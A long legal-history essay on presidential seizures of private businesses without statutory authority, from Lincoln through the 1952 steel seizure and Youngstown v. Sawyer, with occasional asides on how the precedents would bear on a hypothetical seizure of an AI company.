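Midwest Oil gives a president who lacks a statute a better argument than the stewardship theory does, but the president must show a long and open practice that Congress knew about and left alone. Roosevelt's coal plan can't help show this because he never carried it out, so Congress had no seizure to acquiesce in. The United States also didn't own the Pennsylvania mines, as it did the land in Midwest Oil. To use Lamar's reasoning against a private company, a president would need a history of presidents taking over private companies.

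## How often had presidents seized private plants without a statute before 1952?

Truman's lawyers argued that earlier presidents had taken over private businesses in emergencies, and that this practice made his seizure of the steel mills lawful. Two justices reviewed the evidence in their opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Felix Frankfurter, who voted against Truman, added an appendix to his concurrence listing presidential seizures and the statutes on the subject. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who dissented with two colleagues, described many of the same events in Truman's defense. They mostly agreed on what had happened but disagreed about how much of it resembled the steel seizure.

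### Lincoln and the wartime army

Soon after the Civil War began in 1861, Lincoln ordered the seizure of the railroads and telegraph lines leading to Washington. No statute authorized it. Frankfurter thought the order had little bearing on the steel case, because fighting had already interrupted the movement of troops to the capital and Congress had ratified what Lincoln did.

In 1862 Congress passed a statute that recognized a presidential power to take over railroads and telegraph lines and made it a crime to interfere while the government ran them. The bill's sponsors said it only confirmed a power Lincoln already had. Its opponents thought it unnecessary and feared people might read it as a limit on him. Few of these members seem to have believed that Lincoln needed permission, which helps Vinson's side. But they were talking about a president fighting a rebellion close to the capital,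 so their views are weaker evidence about a president who wants to keep a factory open.

Army officers had also taken private property in the field. In Mitchell v. Harmony (1852), a trader who had followed the army into Mexico decided to go no further, and a colonel took his wagons, mules and goods. The trader won damages from the colonel personally because there had been no emergency, and Congress later paid them. In United States v. Russell (1872), the Supreme Court upheld payment for three steamers that the army had used in the Civil War. The Court accepted that officers could take property in an emergency, but only if the danger was "immediate, imminent, and impending" and the army could not get what it needed elsewhere. These cases support a power to take a boat or a wagon train when soldiers need it at once.

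### Wilson's seizures in the First World War

Frankfurter counted eleven industrial seizures by President Woodrow Wilson. In each, Wilson acted under a statute or claimed to. A 1916 law also let the president take over transportation systems in wartime, and Wilson used it to seize the railroads.

The government seized the Massachusetts plant of the gun maker Smith & Wesson on September 13, 1918, after the company failed to make deliveries under a compulsory order. In 1944 Attorney General Francis Biddle told a House committee that none of the wartime statutes covered this seizure, and cited it as an example of inherent power. Frankfurter replied that the officers who took the plant had thought they were acting under a statute, and cited War Department records from 1919. This is a good answer, because a government that relies on a statute isn't claiming the power to act without one, even if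 its officers misread the law.

Some politicians of the time thought a president could act without a statute. In 1918, Congress passed a bill on seizing communications systems over the opposition of Senator Warren Harding, the future president, who thought a president facing a real need ought to seize them without a statute.

### The army at North American Aviation

In June 1941 the United States was arming fast and sending weapons to countries fighting Germany, but it was not yet at war. President Franklin Roosevelt had proclaimed an unlimited national emergency on May 27. North American Aviation had a large plant at what was then Mines Field in Los Angeles, though people usually placed it in neighboring Inglewood. According to the L.A. Daily Mirror's *North American Aviation Strike* (2011), the company was making the Mustang fighter, the B-25 bomber and a training aircraft.

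The workers went on strike in breach of their union's agreement with the company. Roosevelt threatened to put the army in control unless they went back to work. The 12,000 strikers decided on Monday, June 9, to stay out, according to *Aircraft Workers*, a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Roosevelt issued *Executive Order 8773* (1941) the same day, directing the Secretary of War to take possession of the plant and operate it.

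Troops dispersed the union activists. Secretary of War Henry Stimson announced that the strike was over and released a telegram from the colonel in command: "Strike broken wide open. Employees streaming in" (Papers Past, *Army Takes Over Plant*). At first, however, only 900 men came in for a night shift that normally had 6,000, according to Papers Past's *Strike Broken*. The strikers received 8,000 telegrams inviting them back and guaranteeing their protection, and some of the 3,500 troops patrolled the areas where returning workers lived. The army controlled the plant for about three weeks. In *North American Aviation, Inc. Executive order* (1941), dated July 2, Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to give it up.

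Robert Jackson, then Attorney General, publicly defended the seizure as an exercise of the "aggregate" of the president's powers under the Constitution and acts of Congress. Congress had directed the president to equip a larger army, strengthen the navy, protect government property and carry out the Lend-Lease Act, under which the United States supplied friendly countries. Jackson argued that the Take Care Clause gave the president wide discretion over how to execute these laws. He added that a commander in chief should not let the armed forces become "paralyzed" for lack of supplies that Congress had paid for and told him to obtain. He also said that the strike was closer to an insurrection than to a labor dispute.

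Eleven years later, Truman's lawyers relied on this seizure more than on any other, and Jackson was one of the judges. In a long footnote to his concurrence, he explained why it was not a precedent:

- North American had binding contracts to supply the government, and nobody claimed that the steel companies had such contracts.
- The Selective Service Act of 1940 let the president seize plants that refused government orders, so the seizure was consistent with congressional policy.
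- The owners had admitted that the situation was beyond their control, and had all but consented to the seizure.
- The strike broke the union's agreement and national labor leaders approved of the seizure. People also described the strike as a Communist-led protest against Lend-Lease. The steelworkers' dispute was lawful and economic.
- Pickets were forcibly keeping workers from machinery and materials that the government owned.

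Jackson's weakest point is the statute. The 1940 act covered producers that refused an order but, as Justice Clark noted in his concurrence, not those that merely failed to fill one. North American had not refused an order; its workers had walked out. Jackson partly conceded this when he wrote that the company might have objected "on technical grounds". His point about government property is stronger, and it fits the protective power as Monaghan later described it. But protecting the machinery would have justified clearing the gates, not running the plant, as Roosevelt had ordered the army to do.

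The owners' near-consent is probably the most important practical difference, because a company that welcomes the army does not sue. No court reviewed what Roosevelt had done. Jackson later wrote of his own 1941 statements that he would not "bind present judicial judgment by earlier partisan advocacy".

### From Pearl Harbor to the 1943 act

Roosevelt took over two more plants before the attack on Pearl Harbor, one owned by a shipbuilder and one that made aircraft parts. Meanwhile, after the North American strike, Senator Tom Connally had proposed letting the president seize any plant where a stoppage would unduly impede the defense effort. The Senate passed the proposal and the House rejected it. Some House members opposed it because they thought Roosevelt already had the power, so the vote does not show that Congress disapproved of what he was doing, though it does not show consent either.

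Between Congress's declaration of war on December 8, 1941, and the 1943 act, Roosevelt seized five more businesses without a statute. He also took over the nation's coal mines in May 1943, when miners were threatening a nationwide strike. By then Connally's proposal was back before the Senate. He said it would "let the country know that the Congress is squarely behind the President." Senator Millard Tydings offered an amendment that would have expressly validated the coal seizure. The bill's sponsors objected that this would cast doubt on a seizure they considered lawful, and the Senate rejected the amendment.

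The result was the War Labor Disputes Act of June 25, 1943, often called the Smith-Connally Act. It let the president take over a plant, mine or facility equipped to produce materials useful to the war if a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted its work. He first had to find, after an investigation, that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort. The power to seize plants under the act expired at the end of 1946.

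Vinson saw the debates as recognition of a power the president already had. But by Frankfurter's count, Congress had authorized executive seizures at least sixteen times since 1916 and had attached limits each time. Some statutes applied only in wartime, others required the owner to have refused an order first, and many expired. Such limits would have achieved little if presidents could ignore them and rely on the Constitution. Roosevelt had gone to Congress in 1941 when he wanted to take over idle foreign ships in American harbors. He said the government "should have statutory authority", and Congress soon provided it.

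### Frankfurter's count

Frankfurter accepted past practice as evidence of what the Constitution means, but only if it was a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" that Congress had long known about and nobody had questioned, as in *Midwest Oil*. He therefore counted only the seizures made in circumstances like Truman's.

| Seizures | Number | Frankfurter's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, railroads in 1861 | Not counted | Fighting had cut off troops, and Congress ratified the order |
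| Wilson, industrial facilities | 11 | Excluded, since Wilson claimed authority from statutes |
| Franklin Roosevelt, before the June 1943 act | 12 | Total to be sorted |
| – under existing statutes | 3 | Excluded |
| – after the declaration of war | 6 | Excluded |
| – June to December 1941 | 3 | Comparable |

Of the 12 seizures, three had statutory authority and six others came after the declaration of war, which leaves three that came before the declaration and lacked a statute. Vinson also counts three seizures without a statute before the declaration and six after it.

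Excluding the six wartime seizures lowers the total considerably. The exclusion was fair in 1952 because the Solicitor General, who argued Truman's case, had disclaimed any reliance on the powers that come with a declared war. Congress had not declared war in Korea. The six should also be excluded if a president seized an AI company during a technology race with China, unless Congress had declared war. In that case the six would count again, as would anything Congress had said about seizure in the meantime.

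The three remaining seizures are a weak basis for a constitutional custom. One president made them all within six months, while the practice in Midwest Oil had run for decades and concerned the government's own land. Vinson fairly replied that a strike at one aircraft plant threatened national defense far less than a shutdown of the whole steel industry. But his reply bears on how badly Truman needed the power, not on Frankfurter's question of whether Congress had come to accept that presidents had it.

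### Montgomery Ward

Roosevelt's most disputed seizure came after the 1943 act and targeted Montgomery Ward, a company that sold mostly to civilians. It had about 30 million customers, many of them farmers, and sold them clothing, furniture and farm machinery by mail and through more than 600 stores. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) describes the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, as detesting organized labor and the New Deal. In 1942 Avery accepted an agreement with the union at his Chicago warehouse only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to. A year later he refused to renew it and defied the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that handled wartime labor disputes.

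The union struck on April 12, 1944, and on April 25 Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over the company's Chicago facilities. In a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, he condemned "strikes by employers against their Government" and warned that workers in critical war plants might walk out in sympathy. When Avery refused to leave his office, Biddle had soldiers carry him out, and a photograph of the scene ran on front pages across the country.

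Biddle had given Roosevelt a legal opinion three days before the order. He first concluded that the 1943 act covered the company. One of its divisions made parts for military aircraft, and farmers depended on its supplies. It had also obtained priority access to scarce materials by claiming to be essential to the war, so it could hardly deny that when the government wanted it to comply.

Biddle then argued that Roosevelt could act without the statute. He claimed that the Vesting, Commander-in-Chief and Take Care Clauses together allowed a wartime president to take "reasonable steps to prevent nation-wide labor disturbances" that seriously threatened the conduct of the war. He reasoned that modern war requires a "healthy, orderly, and stable civilian economy". On that view, the president could seize almost any large business, even one that made nothing for the army. Biddle thought that the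 statute and the Constitution authorized the seizure "either separately or together". Frankfurter later wrote that the opinion rested on the statute. As Waxman and Weitzman observe, this is technically true but omits Biddle's constitutional argument, much of which the Justice Department reused in 1952.

In a Gallup poll published on May 6, about 60 percent of Americans called the seizure a mistake. One Democratic senator asked whether Biddle wanted to be "an American Himmler". The government had asked a court to order the company not to interfere, but on May 9 Commerce Secretary Jesse Jones returned the property, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018), and the judge dismissed the case. In June, another judge handled the company's suit against the board in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. National War Labor Board* (1944), in the U.S. District Court for the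 District of Columbia, and thought it unnecessary to consider the president's right to seize.

Avery kept resisting the board. After a strike in Detroit in December 1944, Roosevelt had the army take over Montgomery Ward facilities in nine cities. The government sued the same day for a declaration that it was acting lawfully, and lost. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945), Judge Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the 1943 act did not apply because it covered facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", and he could find no dictionary that defined production to include distribution. The company owned three factories, but Roosevelt's order did not cover them.

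Sullivan also rejected the claim of inherent power, but he accepted that a president could act without Congress if the nation would be in danger before Congress had time to respond. He gave Lincoln's seizure of railroads and the 1943 coal seizure as examples. He thought that in a war emergency a president could take a particular railroad that the army needed to move troops, but not every railroad in the country as soon as war began. As far as he knew, the armed forces had enough supplies, and the company's premises were far from the fighting. He concluded that the president could not seize them just because a labor dispute might someday interrupt useful deliveries. Sullivan ruled against a president in the middle of a world war, and Truman's position in 1952 was weaker.

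A divided appeals court reversed the decision. The majority held that "production" included handling and transporting goods, so the 1943 act covered the company. It did not need to decide the constitutional question, though it referred favorably to older cases on emergency power. The company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the war was over, and federal officials returned the property at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945. On November 5 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot because there was no longer a live dispute.

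A federal judge in Kentucky went further in the president's favor in 1944, holding that the seizure of the Ken-Rad Tube and Lamp Corporation was proper with or without a statute. The lower courts had therefore divided on inherent power, and the Supreme Court had not ruled on it.

### Pewee Coal and the bill for a seizure

The Supreme Court did decide what the government owed the owners. Pewee Coal operated one of the mines that Roosevelt took over in May 1943, and the government held it until October 12. The company sued for $36,128.96, its operating losses over the whole period. A lower court found a taking under the Fifth Amendment but awarded only $2,241.26. According to the syllabus of *United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc.* (1951), that was the part of the loss caused by a wage increase ordered by the War Labor Board.

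The justices affirmed the award by five votes to four. Black wrote the main opinion, which Frankfurter, Douglas and Jackson joined. All four voted against Truman a year later, when Douglas cited this decision to show that even a brief seizure is a taking.

The Court did not approve a seizure without a statute in Pewee, even though the coal seizure began almost eight weeks before the 1943 act, because the company was asking for money and not for the return of its mine. Payment was also a limited remedy, since the company recovered about 6 percent of its losses, nearly eight years after the seizure. An owner who lost control of a fast-moving business for five months might recover very little of what the interruption had cost.

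### What the practice proves

Vinson argued, correctly, that the lack of a Supreme Court test did not suggest that earlier seizures were illegal, but it does not suggest that they were legal either. Owners like North American's had no wish to sue, and the government returned Montgomery Ward's property before the justices could rule. Judge David Pine, who heard the steel case first, refused to accept that "several repetitive, unchallenged, illegal acts sanctify those committed thereafter", in a passage quoted by the American Bar Association.

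Congress's record gives a president somewhat more support. Congress backed Lincoln, and in 1943 many members plainly thought that Roosevelt had acted within his powers. But the Senate declined to validate the coal seizure, and Congress instead passed a statute with conditions and an end date. In 1947, when that statute was about to lapse completely, Congress considered and rejected a new seizure power for emergency strikes. A president could cite the 1943 speeches as evidence of acquiescence, but would have to explain why Congress let the power expire.

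Black thought this history didn't matter, writing that even if other presidents had seized businesses without authority from Congress, Congress had not lost its power to make the laws. A judge who follows Frankfurter would look at the practice and find that the three seizures closest to Truman's were all of plants whose output the government wanted for defense. At North American, Roosevelt wanted the aircraft the company was already building, and he gave the plant back once work had resumed. A president who took over an AI developer to decide who may use its models, or to keep its weights, would be claiming much more power than Roosevelt did in 1941.

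## What did the Truman administration argue in the steel case?

President Truman did not rely on a statute when he seized the steel mills in April 1952, so his lawyers had to base their defense on the Constitution. In federal district court, they claimed a power that no judge could limit, and they lost. In the Supreme Court, Solicitor General Philip Perlman claimed a somewhat narrower power and also lost.

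### The war and the wage dispute

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and Truman sent American forces to defend the South under United Nations resolutions. Congress never declared war, but it appropriated more than $130 billion for defense and passed the Defense Production Act, which let the president control wages and prices. Truman proclaimed a national emergency in December 1950, after China joined the fighting. By April 1952, armistice talks had gone on for nine months and American casualties had passed 108,000.

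The steelworkers' contract ran out at the end of 1951. On December 22 Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body with members from business, labor and the public, and the union postponed its strike. In March 1952 the board recommended raises and benefits worth about 26 cents an hour. It also recommended a union shop, which would require workers to join the union. The union accepted these terms, but the companies refused them.

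The companies also wanted to charge more for steel. According to the Secretary of Commerce's *Brief for Petitioner*, they had already offered their workers a package of more than 20 cents an hour, and might have accepted the board's terms in return for a large enough price increase. The government offered about $3 a ton and feared that anything more would wreck its price controls. The United Steelworkers of America, in its own brief, called the affair a price dispute between the government and the industry. If that was right, the government could probably have prevented the strike by letting prices rise, though this would have added somewhat to inflation.

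### The order of April 8

The union gave notice that it would strike at 12:01 a.m. on April 9. Truman issued Executive Order 10340 a few hours before that deadline, ordering Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Truman found that a stoppage "would immediately jeopardize and imperil our national defense". He cited the Constitution, the laws of the United States and his position as commander in chief, but no particular statute.

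The union called off the strike, and little changed inside the mills. Sawyer appointed each company's president as operating manager for the United States and told him to fly the American flag. U.S. Steel's president, Benjamin Fairless, agreed to serve only under protest. The same managers stayed in charge, and the companies could still pay dividends. But Sawyer could now change wages and working conditions, and he soon said he was considering it.

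The next morning, Truman told Congress that government operation of the mills was "thoroughly distasteful to me" and that he wanted it to end as soon as possible. He offered to cooperate on legislation. In a second message on April 21, he accepted that Congress could "reject the course of action I have followed", but asked it to pass something better instead of only telling him what not to do.

Congress did neither. Members introduced more than twenty bills and resolutions. The Senate attached amendments to three spending bills to stop officials from using the money for seizures Congress had not authorized, but those bills had not become law when the Supreme Court heard the case.

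### Why Truman did not use Taft-Hartley

Congress had already provided a procedure for strikes like this one in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which it passed over Truman's veto. The president could appoint a board of inquiry and, after it reported, ask a court to forbid a strike for up to 80 days. If the two sides had not agreed by the end of that period, the president reported to Congress.

Perlman argued that Truman had chosen a different procedure in December. The Defense Production Act also covered labor disputes, and a congressional subcommittee had recognized that a president might use either procedure or both. The companies had taken part in the board's hearings without objecting. By April the union had stayed at work for 99 days without a contract, so Perlman thought it would be unfair to ask a court to make it wait another 80. He also feared that the men would walk out while a new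 board was writing its report.

The companies' lead lawyer was John W. Davis, a former solicitor general who had run for president as a Democrat in 1924. Davis conceded that Truman did not have to use Taft-Hartley, but thought the act made it harder to justify inventing another remedy. He also disputed that the procedure was slow. In a longshoremen's strike, the president had appointed a board on one day and the government had an injunction on the fourth day. Perlman's point about fairness to the union was reasonable, but it better explains why Truman disliked the statute than why he needed a power outside it.

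### Baldridge and Judge Pine

The companies went to court on the night of the seizure. One judge refused to act without hearing from the government, and another denied them a temporary order the next day. Judge David Pine heard their request for an injunction on April 24 and 25, with Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge representing the government.

Pine asked whether the government was claiming that the president had unlimited power in an emergency. Baldridge said that the president could do what the emergency required. When Pine pressed him on whether that power was unlimited, he answered, "I suppose if you carry it to its logical conclusion, that is true," but named two limits, the ballot box and impeachment. He agreed with Pine that the president decides whether there is an emergency and that courts cannot review the decision. Pine then asked whether the Constitution had limited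 the powers of Congress and the courts but not those of the president. Baldridge replied, "That is the way we read Article II."

On April 17, a reporter asked Truman whether he could also seize newspapers and radio stations, and he alarmed the press when he did not rule it out. He retreated after Baldridge's argument. In a public letter of April 27 to a citizen named C. S. Jones, he wrote that his powers came from the Constitution and were limited by it, especially where it protected individual rights. The Justice Department also told Pine that it claimed no power outside the Constitution.

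Davis later read Baldridge's answers aloud to the justices and told them that the administration's retreat had changed only the wording. According to the transcript, he argued that the government still made the president the sole judge of both the emergency and the remedy. He had a point, because Truman's letter acknowledged limits but did not say that a court could enforce them during an emergency.

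On April 29, Pine ruled against the government on every point. He found no authority for the seizure in any statute or in the Constitution, and he expressly rejected Theodore Roosevelt's stewardship theory. He accepted that a strike could do great damage. But he wrote, in a passage quoted in Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that a strike would harm the public less than "a timorous judicial recognition" of a claim to unlimited executive power.

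The union struck as soon as it heard about Pine's injunction. A court of appeals suspended the injunction the next day, and the workers began returning on May 2 after an appeal from Truman. On May 3 the Supreme Court took the case and kept the injunction suspended, but barred Sawyer from changing wages unless both sides agreed. Truman was meeting the companies and the union at the White House that day and had threatened to impose terms if they could not settle. The Court's order prevented him from doing so, and the talks collapsed on May 4.

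### Perlman's case in the Supreme Court

Perlman first tried to keep the justices from ruling on the constitutional question by arguing that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue the government for any losses. Davis answered that if Sawyer had acted without authority, he was a trespasser, and the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the government, might refuse the case. The government promised not to raise that objection, but Davis said that lawyers cannot give a court jurisdiction by agreement.

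On the constitutional question, Perlman described the seizure as a temporary response to an emergency, for which the government would pay. His argument had five steps:

1. **The executive power as a whole.** The government's lawyers read the Vesting Clause as a grant of "all the executive powers of which the Government is capable". They asked the Court to consider it together with the president's other powers, and not to test the order against one clause at a time. Davis replied that Article II goes on to list about ten powers, and that Congress or the courts can check all of them except the pardon and perhaps the power to receive ambassadors. Adding limited powers together did not, in his view, produce an unlimited one.

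2. **The supply of troops.** As commander in chief, the president had to keep soldiers in Korea armed. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that 35 percent of the output of one form of steel went into ammunition, and that 80 percent of this ammunition went to Korea. Davis accepted that an army could seize food or boats in a desperate situation, but he thought this military power did not extend to a civilian emergency at home.

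3. **The execution of defense statutes and treaties.** Congress had approved aid to allies, the Senate had consented to the North Atlantic Treaty, and both houses had voted money for weapons. Perlman argued that Truman could not carry out these commitments without steel. Justice Douglas asked whether the same argument would cover anything in the budget, including farm produce. Davis objected that the president may execute laws but may not proclaim one and then execute that.

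4. **Past practice.** Perlman relied on seizures by Lincoln, Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt, and on members of Congress who had said that presidents already had the power. Justice Jackson, who had defended one of those seizures as attorney general, told him it was no precedent. Perlman also cited *Midwest Oil*, which Davis himself had argued for the government. Davis pointed out that the land in that case belonged to the United States.

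5. **The president's finding of emergency.** Perlman argued that the justices should ask only whether Truman had a substantial basis for his finding. The government had filed sworn statements from Lovett, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission and other officials, and the companies had not contradicted them.

Perlman finally tried to repair what Baldridge had said by giving the courts something to review. The justices doubted that they could review it. Justice Jackson thought it was not the Court's business to decide what counts as an emergency, and Justice Clark noted that the government said it could not reveal some of the relevant facts. If judges cannot see the evidence, a "substantial basis" test limits the president very little. The same problem would arise if the government seized an AI developer based on secret intelligence about China.

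Jackson also asked what would stop a president from seizing producers of any other commodity. Perlman replied that steel went into 84 percent of everything made for the war effort, and that "the end of it is always in this Court". The 84 percent figure shows how important steel was in 1952 but does not supply a rule for other commodities. Perlman's assurance about the Court depends on the kind of review that Jackson and Clark had just questioned.

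### War, but not a declared war

Perlman never settled how far he was relying on the war. On May 12 Justice Douglas asked Perlman whether he was relying on the War Powers Act. Perlman said he was not, but that he relied on "all the authority given the President". The next day he told the justices that the country was at war. Justice Jackson said it looked like war to him too, but that Congress had specifically disclaimed it. Perlman answered that the country was under "war conditions". When Justice Frankfurter reminded him of his answer to Douglas, Perlman pointed out that Truman had issued the order as commander in chief.

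The disclaimer weakened the administration's case, because most of the earlier seizures had come in declared wars or a civil war. But Truman had sent troops to Korea without asking Congress to declare war, so Perlman could hardly claim powers that depended on a declaration.

### What Congress had said

Truman's promise to respect any action by Congress caused trouble in court. When Perlman said that Congress could still reject the seizure, Jackson asked how it could do so if the Constitution gave the power to the president. "Don't you refute your own argument?" he said. Perlman answered that Truman would comply voluntarily. He told Chief Justice Vinson that he did not concede that Congress had any power to overrule the president, but later the same day he said there was "no question about the power of Congress". If Congress could take away the power to seize, that power did not belong to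 the president alone, and Congress's earlier laws on seizure mattered a great deal.

Perlman also argued that Congress had shown it was content with the seizure by doing nothing for a month. Frankfurter asked what that meant legally. Justice Burton suggested that Congress might have been waiting for the courts, which seems at least as likely. On April 14 Congress had extended some of the president's emergency powers, but warned that nothing in the new act authorized the seizure of private plants other than public utilities. The government answered that Truman had not relied on any of the powers the act extended.

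The companies had better evidence from 1947, when Congress considered letting the government seize plants in emergency strikes as it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act, and rejected the idea. The Supreme Court opinions describe that choice as deliberate. Many members of Congress feared that seizure would interfere with bargaining between companies and unions. Senator Robert Taft, the act's main sponsor, said that Congress could pass a special law if the 80 days ran out and the emergency remained.

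The government replied, correctly, that the act did not forbid seizure. Refusing to grant a power is not quite the same as prohibiting its use, especially if some members of Congress think the president already has it. But Taft had described almost exactly the situation Truman later faced, and had said the president should come back to Congress.

Davis also pointed to the limits in Congress's other seizure statutes, as Frankfurter later did in his concurrence. Two such laws were still in force in 1952: the Selective Service Act of 1948 and a part of the Defense Production Act that let the president requisition supplies and condemn land. Perlman conceded that Truman had followed neither law's procedures. When Frankfurter asked about the requisition power, Perlman said that using it might require lawsuits in every federal district.

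### Black's answer

On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Black, writing for the Court, agreed with Pine that the case was ready to decide, partly because the owners might not be able to recover their losses later.

Black began his opinion in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer* with the mill owners' argument that Truman's order "amounts to lawmaking", which he adopted. He reasoned that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had refused to provide one in 1947. He dealt briefly with the Commander-in-Chief Clause, finding that it did not let a president take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production.

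That left the executive power and the duty to execute the laws. Black thought this duty refutes the idea that the president is a lawmaker. Under the Constitution, the president's part in making laws is to recommend and veto them. Truman's order set his own policy instead of carrying out a policy of Congress in the way Congress had prescribed. Black compared the order to a statute because it opened with reasons, set rules for people to follow and let an official make more rules. He wrote that Congress could have done all of this, and that the Constitution did not give this power to anyone else.

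The comparison with a statute is the weakest part of Black's opinion. Presidents issue many lawful orders that give reasons and let officials fill in the details, including orders to the armed forces. Black's argument about what this order did is more convincing. It took control of private businesses from their owners and let an official set the wages of several hundred thousand people. Congress normally decides such matters, and it had already legislated on them. By Black's reasoning, even a genuine emergency would not have made the order lawful, because an urgent need for a rule does not give the president the power to make it.

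### The strike that followed

The steelworkers walked out as soon as the Court ruled. About 560,000 workers struck for 53 days. Truman asked Congress on June 10 for authority to seize the mills. Congress declined and asked him to use Taft-Hartley, but he refused. The strike ended on July 24 on nearly the terms the union had wanted four months earlier, and the companies got a larger price increase than the government had offered in April.

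The government had predicted disaster from a much shorter stoppage. Lovett had sworn that any cut in steel production, "even for a short period of time," would endanger the troops and the nation. Another official estimated that a one-week stoppage could delay engines and turbines by up to a month. The Secretary of Commerce said shipyards had enough steel on hand to finish only 21 of 98 ships under construction.

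Some of the damage the administration had predicted occurred. The industry had shipped about 6.95 million tons of steel products in March. At that rate, a complete shutdown of 53 days would have reduced shipments by roughly 12 million tons, although not every mill closed. In July the Army shut its largest shell-making plant for lack of steel, and Lovett said that no enemy bombing could have shut down so many mills for so long.

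Yet the front in Korea held through the summer, so the immediate peril that Truman's lawyers had described did not arrive in the first weeks. One reason is that the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission directly used only about 15 percent of the steel shipped, and manufacturers had stocks of many types. The government's defenders could fairly answer that manufacturers had time to build up those stocks because the seizure had kept the mills working for most of the previous eight weeks. They could also point out that total stocks are misleading when a jet engine needs one particular alloy.

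Truman's conduct is hard to reconcile with the emergency his lawyers had claimed. For seven weeks, a statute allowed him to ask a court to order the strikers back to work, and Congress was urging him to use it. He thought this would be unfair to the union, and he may have been right. But if he had believed that every day without steel put the country's survival at risk, he probably would have tried it anyway.

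## What did the Vinson dissent argue, and what did the other justices leave open?

Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote the dissent, which Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton joined. They would have let Truman keep the steel mills because they thought a president could act without a specific statute to save programs that Congress had enacted. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, also believed in a presidential emergency power, and Justices Harold Burton, Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson did not completely rule one out. Truman lost because these four thought Congress had already decided how to deal with such a strike.

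### Vinson's advice to Truman

Vinson had been Truman's Treasury secretary, and he kept advising Truman privately after becoming chief justice in 1946. According to Joshua Korman's primer on the case, Truman asked Vinson before the seizure whether it would be legal, and Vinson said the Court would probably uphold it. The book introduction *A Question of Temperament* adds that Vinson assured Truman of a majority.

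Korman took the story from David McCullough's 1992 biography of Truman, so it is second-hand. Five of that year's law clerks discussed the case in 2007, and *Supreme Court Law Clerks' Recollections of October Term 1951* (Hileman, Mikva and colleagues, 2008) records what they said. Abner Mikva, who had worked for Minton, remembered that Vinson and Minton played poker at the White House. He thought Minton had been there some nights before the decision, but did not know whether that was before the seizure.

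If the story is true, Vinson judged an action he had privately approved, which is a good reason to doubt his impartiality but does not make his legal argument wrong. Minton seems to have cared less about the argument. Mikva recalled that Minton saw the case as a simple question of loyalty to the president and was content to join whatever Vinson wrote.

### The emergency and the defense programs

Vinson began his dissent by writing that anyone who thought the case involved extraordinary powers should remember that "these are extraordinary times". He described the fighting in Korea, the Soviet Union's large forces and America's treaties with its allies. Congress itself had spoken of "a struggle for survival" when it gave the president power to draft soldiers.

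The majority did not deny the danger. William O. Douglas and Vinson said in nearly the same words that an emergency does not create power but may be an occasion for using it. They disagreed about who held the power, which Douglas thought belonged to Congress. Jackson added that the framers knew about emergencies but wrote almost nothing about them into the Constitution, beyond allowing the suspension of habeas corpus during a rebellion or invasion. He suspected they had feared that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

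Vinson then turned to the laws Truman had to carry out. Congress had raised defense appropriations from an average of less than $13 billion a year before the war to $60 billion for fiscal 1952. It had also approved military aid for allies and set up price and wage controls. Vinson argued that the Take Care Clause required Truman to execute all these programs together. A strike would stop weapons production, and a large price increase to prevent one would wreck the controls.

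Vinson's argument was more careful than Baldridge's in the district court because it tied the president's power to things Congress wanted done. James Paul, one of Vinson's clerks, stressed in 2007 that Vinson had not claimed sweeping powers for the commander in chief. Frankfurter answered with a line from an earlier dissent by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, that the duty to execute the laws "does not go beyond the laws". Jackson pointed out that Congress may choose to supply the armed forces through private companies that bargain freely with their workers, and that lawful disputes come with that choice. This is the better argument, since a vote to buy tanks does not show that Congress will accept every way of getting them.

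Vinson relied on the officials' sworn statements to establish the need for steel. He cited Lovett's statement that military goods used 84 percent of the output of certain alloy steels, a narrower claim than the one Perlman had made in court. Vinson assumed, without deciding, that judges could review a president's finding of an emergency, and he saw no basis for rejecting Truman's. He dismissed worries about the seizure of a farm or a corner grocery, because Truman had faced the shutdown of a whole industry.

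This part of the dissent has held up fairly well. According to conference notes that Hileman and colleagues quote, Jackson told the other justices that he would accept the president's judgment that there was an emergency. The front in Korea held during the strike that followed, but Korman, citing Truman's memoirs, notes that General James Van Fleet later reported ammunition shortages there in the summer and early fall of 1952. The strike may not have been the only cause. Vinson's fears were still reasonable, but they did not settle whether Truman had the power to act on them.

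### Holding things in place until Congress acts

Vinson compared the seizure to a judicial stay, an order that keeps things as they are until a court decides a case. Truman had kept the mills running, told Congress the next morning and promised to accept whatever it decided. Vinson thought that if this was unlawful, a president facing disaster could only send Congress a message recommending action. He called this a "messenger-boy concept" of the office and warned that Congress might have no programs left to save by the time it acted.

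Vinson also argued that the Constitution does not expressly give Congress the power to take private property, so there was no reason to think Congress alone held it. Douglas replied that only Congress can raise the money to pay the owners. Vinson said the Fifth Amendment assured the owners of payment "if the taking is not otherwise unlawful", but the Court still had to decide whether the taking was unlawful.

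Frankfurter doubted that Truman had needed to act before Congress could. During the 1950 debate on the Defense Production Act, Senator Irving Ives had said that Congress expected to take only short recesses during the emergency, so it would be "readily available" to pass a law if a serious stoppage threatened. Frankfurter also thought that strikes in basic industries give plenty of warning. The steelworkers' union first gave notice on December 18, more than three months before the seizure, and Truman could have asked for a seizure law at any time after that.

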